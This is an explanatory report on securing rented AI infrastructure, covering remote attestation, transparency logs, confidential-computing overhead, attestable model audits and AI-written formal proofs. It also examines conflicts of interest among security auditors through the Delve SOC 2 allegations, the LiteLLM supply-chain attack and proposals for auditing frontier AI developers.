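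Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt the data before working on it. Anyone with enough control over the machine can then read the prompts and the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who or what might have that control: the host's operating system, the software that divides the server among customers, another tenant, or a person with physical access to the machine. In confidential computing, the hardware sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the host's software never holds. Intel calls its version for processors TDX. NVIDIA extends the protected area to its GPUs and encrypts the links between them.

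### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a chip shows a distant party what is in the protected area. This is unrelated to the attestation an accountant provides. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip, where software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A customer who trusts the chip maker can then use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

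As the protected area starts, the hardware measures the firmware and software that go into it. To measure a component means to compute its hash, or fingerprint. The hardware combines these hashes in a chain. If *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component to load and ‖ means joining two strings, the running measurement is

*m*ᵢ = hash(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ hash(*c*ᵢ))

The final value, *m*, depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. An intruder who replaces the GPU driver with an altered one can't restore the old value by loading something else afterwards.

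The customer then sends the server a random number, *r*, that it has never used before. Inside the protected area, the server creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the new public key, *p*:

*S* = sign(*m*, *r*, *p*)

The random number proves that the statement is fresh. Without it, a provider could save one statement from a well-configured server and send it to customers for years.

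The customer checks the signature and the random number, then compares *m* with its reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. If all three checks pass, the customer uses *p* to encrypt whatever secret the server needs. Only that server can decrypt it, because the private key never leaves the protected area. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this sequence to deliver a model's weights to a machine that the developer does not control.

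### Releasing weights to a rented server

Suppose a developer rents a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs to run a model whose weights take up 800 gigabytes. The developer encrypts the weights at its own office and uploads them to the provider's storage. Anyone who copies them from there can't use them without the decryption key, which stays on a key server that the developer controls. The developer also prepares the software for the rented machine (an operating system, a GPU driver and the program that serves the model) and records the software's measurement.

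1. The provider starts the developer's software in a protected area. The processor measures the software, and each GPU measures its own firmware.
2. The key server sends a new random number.
3. The rented server replies with signed statements from the processor and the eight GPUs.
4. The key server checks every signature, confirms the random number, and compares the measurements with the developer's list and with the values that the chip makers publish for their firmware.
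5. Everything matches, so the key server encrypts the decryption key and sends it. The rented server decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. At that rate, each of the eight GPUs could load its 100-gigabyte share in about 10 seconds.

A month later, the provider installs a routine security patch to the GPUs' firmware and restarts the server. The new measurement is not on the developer's list, so the key server withholds the key and the model stays offline until someone at the developer examines and approves the release. If this takes weeks, the developer will lose rented time or leave old firmware running, but approving every release automatically would make the check much less useful. If a researcher finds a flaw in an old version, the developer can delete that version from the list, and no server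 running it will get the key again.

### What a match proves

A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded code matching the reference value. A customer learns less from a SOC 2 report, because the auditor may have sampled only a few dozen changes months earlier. To fake the result, a provider would have to break the chip's security, which is much harder than editing a screenshot.

The check does not prove that the code is safe. If the program that serves the model has a bug that lets an attacker read the server's memory with a carefully written prompt, the program will still pass the check every time. The measurement also describes only the software at launch, so it may not change if an attacker later breaks in through such a bug.

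A match with the reference values also doesn't show that people are trustworthy. The provider's administrators can't read the protected memory, but they can still switch the server off. An employee at the developer who maintains the list of reference values could add a program that sends the weights elsewhere, and the key server would then release the key to that program. An auditor should therefore examine who can change the list more closely than who can log in to the rented machine.

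The signature also doesn't show which building the chip is in or who can touch it. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated hardware protections of this kind. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes servers built on the company's own chips, includes such attackers in its threat model. Apple aims to make hardware attacks expensive at large scale and to prevent small attacks from targeting a chosen person.

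Attestation would therefore settle only part of Habryka's dispute with Anthropic about weights in other companies' data centres. With a key server in place, an executive's approval and an administrator's password would no longer be enough to reach the weights, but a team that could break the chip's protection might still reach them.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

In the example, the developer knew what the software's measurement represented because it had built the software. A customer who only sends prompts to an inference company did not build the software. If the company supplies both the software and the reference value, a match proves only that the two agree.

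A **transparency log** is a public list of software measurements, one for each release. The provider can add entries but can't secretly remove any, and the customer's device won't use a server whose measurement is not on the list. The provider could still release harmful software, but it would have to list that release publicly, so it could not secretly run a special version for one targeted customer.

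A common way to build such a log is to hash every entry, then hash the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one value remains. Anyone who saves that top value can later detect a change to any old entry, because the change would alter the top value too. A customer needs only about log₂ *n* hashes to confirm that a log of *n* entries contains a particular one, or about 20 for a million entries. The operator could still show a false log to one customer and the real log to everyone else, so customers or independent monitors have to compare the top values they have received to catch this.

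A log entry points to a compiled program, which is hard to read. Researchers would rather read the source code, but they then need to know that it produces that program. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files because the tools may insert the time or a folder name. In a **reproducible build**, the publisher removes these differences so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash. A researcher can then connect the source code to the compiled file, the file to the log entry, and the log entry to the chip's signed statement.

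An inference company could publish all of its serving software in this way and still keep a model secret. Schnabl and colleagues note that the public software can be open source while only the weights remain confidential.

### Private Cloud Compute

In *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Mortensen (2025) asks whether a "private" AI service only promises to restrict how it uses people's data or has technical limits on what it can do with that data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is the best-known deployed attempt to build such limits.

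The user's device performs the check automatically. It encrypts each request only for specific servers whose attested measurements match a release in Apple's public log. The machines that route the request can't read it. Apple left out the remote login that administrators would normally use to repair a server, and only pre-approved records can leave the server. The hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the server is running, so what runs later is more likely to match what the chip measured at launch. Each restart destroys the keys to the server's data storage.

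Apple promises to publish every production release of its Private Cloud Compute software so that outsiders can inspect it. It also provides tools for running a modified version on a Mac, and AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports a top reward of $1 million for a serious break. But Apple may take up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software, so phones can use a version for weeks before any outsider has examined it. Apple has promised source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form.

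Apple has two defences against physical attackers. The first is inspection. Before Apple seals a server, it photographs the components at high resolution and arms a switch that detects tampering. Several of its teams inspect the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The second defence makes it hard to route a particular person's requests to a compromised server. A relay run by an outside company hides the user's internet address, and the device encrypts each request for only a few servers. If Apple had *N* servers and each device chose *k* of them at random, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt a share *k*/*N* of requests but could not choose which ones. With 1,000 servers and 10 chosen each time, that share is 1%.

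In June 2026 Apple moved part of this service onto other companies' equipment. An Apple executive said Private Cloud Compute now extends to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, according to *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (新浪网 [Sina], 2026). Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that the new Siri assistant runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and a custom version of Google's Gemini model. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said outside researchers can continuously check the design, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. Users of the extended service still have more companies to trust, because Apple designed its original defences for servers it built itself, and in the extended service those defences also depend on NVIDIA's chips and Google's control of its buildings.

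Private Cloud Compute protects users' prompts from the company that runs the service. It was not designed to protect one company's model weights from another, so it is a better template for an inference company that serves openly published models than for a developer that rents a training cluster.

### What confidential computing costs

Providers will use these protections widely only if they don't waste too much expensive hardware. Two 2026 studies compared the same machines with confidential mode on and off and got quite different results.

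| Setup | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s serving a large model | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s serving the same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, software as shipped | 35 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100 serving a 7-billion-parameter model | 15% fewer tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |
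| One H100 serving a 30-billion-parameter model | 17% fewer tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |

The H100 figures come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential result. Dividing by the ordinary server's result gives the 15% and 17% losses in the table. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22% with the smaller model and 28% with the larger one. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar machines to reserve 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

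Asad and Grunseid trace most of the slowdown to communication. The GPUs calculate about as fast as before, but every command from the processor to a GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. In an artificial test, the processor sent 181 separate commands for each step of generating text, and a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the processor sent the same work as one prepared batch, the step took 1.04 times as long. That difference explains how the same GPU can lose more than a third of its speed in one configuration and under 1% in another. Training is harder to tune because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

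The low figures warrant some caution because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in them. They say NVIDIA reached a similar result, but NVIDIA sells the chips. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla, tested an older GPU and did not take the detailed measurements that would show where the time went. Neither study tested whether the protection holds against an attacker, and Wang and colleagues tested with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off.

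A 3% loss is probably acceptable for a company serving models from single machines, though it would still come to about $38 million a month on a bill the size of Anthropic's for the Colossus sites. These results don't show how much a large training run would lose. Asad and Grunseid tested one server, and they expect traffic between servers to be structurally harder to protect. Training clusters depend on that traffic, and standard audits also tend to miss it.

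### Audits that produce their own proof

In an ordinary audit, the provider may show the auditor one system and run another for its customers, and even better auditors can't remove this weakness. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to prevent this for tests of AI models. Their design is also meant to keep the test secret, so that nobody can prepare for it, and to keep the developer's weights secret from the auditor.

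The auditor and the developer both check the attestation of a protected machine that neither can look inside. The auditor then sends it the encrypted test, and the developer sends it the encrypted weights. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. When a customer later uses the model, another protected machine confirms that its loaded weights match the hash in the log. It then signs each answer, so the customer can verify that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

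The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small Llama model and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU.

Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected machine, $2.61 on similar processors without protection, and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues summarise this as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but the second figure compares unprotected processors with the GPU. At their own prices, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also about 110 times slower. They estimated that using GPUs with confidential computing might reduce the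 overhead to about five times. The later B200 results suggest that it could be much lower, although those results exclude the time needed for start-up and attestation.

The design still requires everyone to trust the company that makes the protected hardware, in this case Amazon. The auditor could repeat the test on hardware from a second maker, but that helps in one way and hurts in another. Suppose each maker's protection has a chance *q* of being broken, independently of the other's. A forger who has to produce matching results on both succeeds with probability *q*², while a thief who needs to break only one of them succeeds with probability

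1 − (1 − *q*)²

If *q* is 5%, the chance of a forged result falls to 0.25%, but the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%. A developer concerned mainly about theft should therefore prefer a single platform. Customers can still extract some information from the model through their prompts, which Schnabl and colleagues list as a remaining gap.

The prototype tested how a model behaves, but security auditors could also tie their results to a hash. A certificate could include the measurement of the software that the auditor examined, so that customers could check whether their own server still runs it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. At present, a SOC 2 report stays in circulation even if the provider has since replaced half of the software it describes.

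### Machine-checked proofs

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it has dangerous bugs. Developers usually look for these by testing. In one common method, called fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. The tool can't try every possible input, because there are 2⁶⁴ that are just eight bytes long, and trying those at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

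A formal proof can cover every input at once. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and then a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. These proofs used to take experts years, so few companies could justify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing them, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

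On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents these as evidence that formal verification no longer takes years. The team turned each existing fuzz test into a specification that the program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then proved that this holds for any input under 64 megabytes, not only for the inputs that a fuzzing tool tries.

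According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for any auditor to read, but the proof checker can process it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

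The proofs cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries and do not rule out other bugs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They treat each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Asad and Grunseid's AI server used Intel processors, which run a different instruction set, x86, and the programs that serve large models use many threads and several GPUs. The proofs also do not address who may read a weight file.

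A result from the end of October addresses one of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux, which Leip believes is the first of its kind to be published. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Proofs about compiled programs work well with attestation. A provider could publish a proof that a particular file never crashes on any permitted input, and the chip could confirm by hash that the server loaded that file. A customer could check both without asking for an auditor's opinion. For now this would cover only small parts of a server, such as a library that reads files from strangers, but those parts are worth protecting because attackers often enter through them.

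The proof is only as useful as its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the right properties and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but the point is sound. A program can be proven never to crash and still send every customer's data to the wrong person. The Ethereum Foundation's notes on another project that uses RISC-V list further things a reader has to trust, including the description of the processor and the tools that translate code into the proof system.

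These gaps have caused problems in practice. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that produced wrong results because of a bug in a lower layer it relied on. Its developers could correctly attribute the bug to that layer, but their users still had corrupted cryptography. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends that companies state exactly what they verified, against which specification, and under what assumptions. A buyer can ask about each of these. An auditor could also help by judging whether the specification covers what customers care about, since the proof checker has already checked the rest.

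### Who must still be trusted

Each kind of evidence removes the need to trust somebody, usually the provider, and leaves the customer relying on others.

| Signal | Claim it supports | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-in rating | The company's public systems show few known weaknesses | The rating firm |
| FedRAMP 20x's machine-readable evidence | The provider's settings met the requirements when its scripts ran | The provider, and the assessor who tested the scripts |
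| Remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded software with a known hash | The chip maker, and whoever controls the building |
| Release of a key after attestation | Only approved software received the key to the weights | The same parties, and the developer's staff who approve software |
| Transparency log | The server runs a release that the provider has publicly listed | Those who compare copies of the log and inspect the releases |
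| Reproducible build | The published source code produces the listed program | Those who review the source, and the makers of the build tools |
| Attestable audit | A specific model got a specific result on a specific test | The hardware maker, and the auditor who wrote the test |
| Machine-checked proof | A program has a stated property for every input covered | Whoever wrote the specification and the model of the computer, and the makers of the proof checker |

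## Can an audit be trusted when the provider pays for it?

In most security audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm the next year. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. TechInformed notes that the AICPA expects accountants to be independent in fact and appearance. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the client or run the controls being tested, but can take the client's fee.

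Competition among auditors can make this conflict worse. Suppose a clean SOC 2 report would bring an inference company $500,000 in new business. A strict auditor charges $40,000 and gives the company an 80% chance of a clean opinion, while a lenient one charges $10,000 and gives it a 99% chance. The company's expected gain is $360,000 with the strict auditor (0.8 × $500,000 − $40,000) and $485,000 with the lenient one. Most of the difference comes from the higher chance of a clean opinion, so the company could still choose the lenient auditor even if the strict one charged nothing.

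The company would do better with the strict firm if customers valued the lenient firm's reports at a little over a quarter less, but few customers look closely at who signed a report. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company directors about "audit mills" that sell cheap, easy SOC reports.

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their licences, their reputations or a lawsuit if somebody discovers that they did bad work, but discovery is less likely because SOC 2 reports circulate privately.

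Many of the software platforms that collect audit evidence also refer customers to audit firms, which creates another conflict of interest. If a platform sends a firm 300 clients a year at $3,000 each, the firm risks $3,000 by failing one client but $900,000 a year by upsetting the platform.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and it promised results in days. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

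In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports public, and that the reports were fraudulent. People from several of these customers compared notes and, in March 2026, published an analysis titled *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence to adopt, and relied on audit firms that signed without testing.

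The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on staff computers appeared in 493 of them, and nearly as many shared the same grammatical mistakes. This finding is the most widely repeated, but it is fairly weak evidence because companies that use the same software often adopt the same controls in the same words.

Test results should depend on what the auditor found at each company, but the tests and results were identical in all 259 Type II reports. Every report stated that the auditor could not test the handling of security incidents because none had occurred, and the sentence was missing the same word each time. Every report also stated that no key person had changed roles and no customer had left. For a control that required cyber insurance, every report gave a result about the absence of incidents rather than whether the company had bought a policy.

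Any one of these reports could look normal, since controls often go unused for a few months. The pattern appears only across many reports. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than two in a million. It is far more likely that somebody copied the sentence.

Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results, but left blank the company's description of itself, its network diagram and its signature. An auditor can't have examined a system that nobody had yet described. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, adds that the same string of random letters appeared as test data in all 259 Type II reports.

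According to DeepDelver, Delve also offered customers a list of ten standard risks and ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. DeepDelver wrote that Delve published a web page describing a customer's strong security before the customer had done any work, and marked employees who had done nothing as having finished their training and background checks.

The price was another warning sign. Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have earned only $30 an hour, leaving nothing for the auditors. The customer says it received only an automated scan.

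Delve told this customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. That reassures a company that needs certification quickly, but if nobody ever fails, the people who rely on the certification learn nothing from it.

Delve's customer was partly to blame. It knew the policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to security questions from the customer's own clients. Many of those clients never opened the SOC 2 report, and the trouble began when a few asked for the penetration test.

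The claim about the auditors is the hardest to judge. DeepDelver says that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, and calls both firms Indian certification mills operating through empty US companies. The leaked drafts can't show what those firms did after receiving the drafts. The auditors' working papers, which record their tests, would settle the question, but they are not public.

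### Delve's response

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final versions. It argued that reports overlap because customers use standard controls and auditors supply the templates. It described its ready-made minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit.

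This explains the shared wording of the controls but not the identical test results. By Delve's own account, the customer also receives a draft report before the auditors test anything. A draft could leave the results blank at that stage, but according to DeepDelver, the leaked drafts already included results.

Four days later, Delve offered every customer a free re-audit, a free penetration test and letters from auditors to show to worried clients. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, followed in early April with a longer statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had halted all automation that touched audits. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false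 pretences, stealing its audit-tracking spreadsheet and using it in a smear campaign.

Kaushik had told customers in December that human error made the document public. Both accounts could be true, and neither affects what the reports contain. Delve confirmed that the spreadsheet was genuine by calling it stolen, although Kaushik maintains that the posts mix fabricated claims with selective screenshots.

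A re-audit can show whether a customer's controls work now, but not whether the original auditor tested them. It also has its own conflict of interest, because Delve introduces the auditor, pays the fee and badly needs clean results.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. No court ruling or enforcement action against Delve was publicly known by early December 2026. ComplianceHub describes a class action in Texas, amended on 5 April, that names Delve as a defendant and repeats many of DeepDelver's claims. The plaintiffs still have to prove those claims. WeMoral reports that a California suit of 21 April also names Delve, but *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from Hausfeld, one of the law firms that filed the suit, does not mention the company.

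### LiteLLM

Both lawsuits concern a theft of data from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but it used software from a company that was. That software, LiteLLM, gives developers a single way to reach more than 100 models. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. Delve had handled the work for both, according to a TechCrunch report that TechInformed cites.

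On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. The malware collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. A bug in the malware caused a crash that led a researcher to discover it, and PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. A week later, programmers and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, 40 minutes would mean nearly 100,000 downloads, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

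The malware alone does not show that LiteLLM's certificate was false. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. Someone, possibly the same attackers, had compromised Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM said it had made the damage worse by not restricting the scanner to a known version, storing long-lived release passwords where the scanner could read them, and sharing one build environment across projects.

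A careful auditor might have questioned those passwords. But the SOC 2 criteria on suppliers don't require a company to pin the version of every tool it uses, so an honest auditor could have tested LiteLLM thoroughly and still given a clean opinion. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that a SOC 2 report covers particular controls over a limited period and is not meant to guarantee security.

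A single breach is weak evidence that a company's audit was fake. Suppose 6% of companies with fake audits suffer a serious breach each year, compared with 4% of companies with real ones. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that LiteLLM's audit was fake should raise that to 60% after the breach (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04)). The breach would be strong evidence only if real audits prevented most attacks.

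On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certificates using new auditors and Vanta, a competitor of Delve. According to ComplianceHub, the Texas plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission. The announcement is weak evidence, because a company whose customers doubt its certificate needs a new one even if the old one was sound.

### Who checks the auditors?

US accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports have to undergo peer review. Roughly every three years, another accounting firm examines their quality controls and a selection of their work, which must include SOC 2 reports. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the provider. However, a separate body has to approve the reviewer and accept the findings.

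A new audit firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the programme. If it signs 20 reports a month, it can issue 360 before a peer reviewer looks at any of them. Until that review is done, the firm has no result to show customers who ask for one.

Reviewers can also miss the kind of pattern that exposed Delve, because someone who reads three of the 360 reports may find each one plausible. AICPA's peer review body has since told reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and tests across different clients, according to WeMoral. AICPA also warned in 2026 about very fast and cheap SOC work and introduced extra monitoring from June. How much this achieves will depend on whether the monitors compare many reports from the same firm. Comparing the text of a year's reports would take minutes and require no knowledge of GPU clusters.

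Customers can make a rough check themselves by asking how many clients an audit firm has, as IANS suggests. If five auditors each work 1,800 hours a year and share 300 clients, they can spend at most 30 hours on each on average, including writing the report.

Accreditation bodies do a similar job for ISO certificates, reading a certifier's files and sending observers to watch its auditors at work. Auditors are probably more careful when observed, and certifiers pay their accreditation bodies too. Buyers can look up many accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, an international database.

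### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement involving 473 factories.

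The researchers split the factories into two groups at random. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of these factories. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

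Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned them. This suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused the false reports. Factories under the new arrangement also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

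The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses. A regulator that adopted only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

Security audits also differ from pollution audits in three ways. An engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent security auditors can examine the same cluster and honestly disagree about whether its access controls are adequate. The Gujarat regulator had legal power over the factories, while most AI hosts buy audits voluntarily and could leave a scheme they disliked. A chimney reading also reveals few secrets, whereas the results of a detailed test of a host's defences would be useful to a thief.

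The comparison fits best for parts of an audit that have a definite answer. A second auditor can repeat a query for administrator accounts that lack two-factor authentication, or log in as a customer and count the visible machines. If the results differ from the original report, and the system hasn't changed in between, the original auditor needs to explain the difference.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

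In January 2026, two months before the allegations against Delve, Brundage and colleagues proposed similar scrutiny for the developers of the most advanced AI. They would grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

The paper recommends AAL-1, which represents the best of what outside assessors do now, as a minimum for advanced developers generally. It recommends that the leading developers soon move up to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave still less to be taken on trust, but auditors can't yet reach them.

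The assurance levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how secure the company is, so a developer could undergo an AAL-2 audit and get a terrible result. RAND's security levels describe which attackers the defences should stop. A customer would ideally want to know both that and how thoroughly someone checked the defences.

Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on information from the company, so a developer that fabricated its evidence well might pass an AAL-1 audit. AAL-4, the level designed to rule out such deception, is not yet available.

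Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors disclose their financial ties to clients. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, but they do not settle on one.

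Under a new accreditation programme, auditors would qualify at different tiers and in particular specialties. The specialties would help with hosting, because an auditor who is good at testing chatbots may know nothing about management controllers. A separate non-profit body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors examine the work of firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, under the board's oversight.

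Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. These organisations could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. They also know better than most how little access outside assessors currently get.

### Which remedies would suit AI hosts?

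A remedy for AI hosts has to be affordable, protect secrets and be feasible with the few people who understand large GPU clusters. The table's ratings are estimates for a scheme that covers these hosts.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect on confidentiality | Extra demand for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with payment from a pool | Low, once someone collects the fees | The host can't refuse an auditor it distrusts | Low, if the pool contains the right specialists |
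| Repeating one audit in ten | About 10% | Another team sees sensitive systems | About 10% |
| Comparing all of a firm's reports | Very low | An overseer has to hold confidential reports | Almost none |
| Accreditation for AI specialists | Moderate | Little change | The supply of auditors may shrink at first |
| A body that audits auditors | High | Inspectors read auditors' files | High, because it recruits from the same small group |
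| A large customer chooses and pays the auditor | Moderate | The customer learns about the host's defences | High, if several customers commission separate audits |

Payment from a pool is cheap to run but difficult to start. A host that joins accepts a higher risk of failing its audit, while its competitors can still hire a lenient auditor, so customers or lawmakers would have to insist that hosts join. Random assignment also stops hosts from refusing an auditor when they may have good reason to, such as when the auditor also works for a competitor. The scheme could let each host reject one name from a list of three, but every rejection would give the host back some of the choice that caused the problem.

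Repeating a sample of audits is relatively inexpensive. If an audit costs $50,000 and the overseer repeats one in ten in full, hosts pay an average of $5,000 more each. The overseer can keep secret which audits it will repeat until the original auditor has signed, so the auditor has to treat every audit as one that may be checked.

Confidentiality limits both measures. Each additional auditor who learns how a host protects its weights is another person a thief could bribe. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an auditing team read the most sensitive material, on the host's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Remote attestation could reduce the exposure further, because a second auditor could verify which software a server had loaded without seeing the weights. It would not help with cameras, locks or staff vetting, which somebody has to check on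 site.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve quickly with money. If ten people in a country can properly test a training cluster's internal network and a new oversight body hires three of them, seven are left to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms subcontract or form consortia, so that one specialist can serve several firms. But a specialist who works for many auditors may check work they helped produce.

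Large developers can negotiate access for their own auditor in the rental contract, without waiting for a new institution. For Anthropic, a $500,000 audit would add 0.04% to one month's bill for the Colossus sites. The customer, rather than the host, would then have influence over the auditor, and customers usually want to know about problems before they move their weights in. After the move, though, a developer that has told regulators and investors that its weights are safe may not want to publish a bad report about the building that holds them.

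Smaller customers can't buy that access. For them, comparing reports is the most promising measure, because it needs few experts and could have exposed the Delve drafts' identical results without a leak. The AICPA or a state licensing board could require audit firms to file every SOC 2 report confidentially, and could then search the reports for repeated test results. This would catch clumsy copying, but a dishonest firm could use a language model to word each report differently. An overseer would then have to compare the reports with the auditors' working papers and with the systems.

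## Are certified providers breached less often?

An honest audit helps customers only if the firms that pass it are harder to break into than the firms that don't. HITRUST makes the boldest claim that they are. Its *2026 Trust Report* (2026) states that 0.38% of HITRUST-certified environments reported a breach in 2025. HITRUST compares this with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had suffered a breach, and argues that certification like its own materially reduces the risk.

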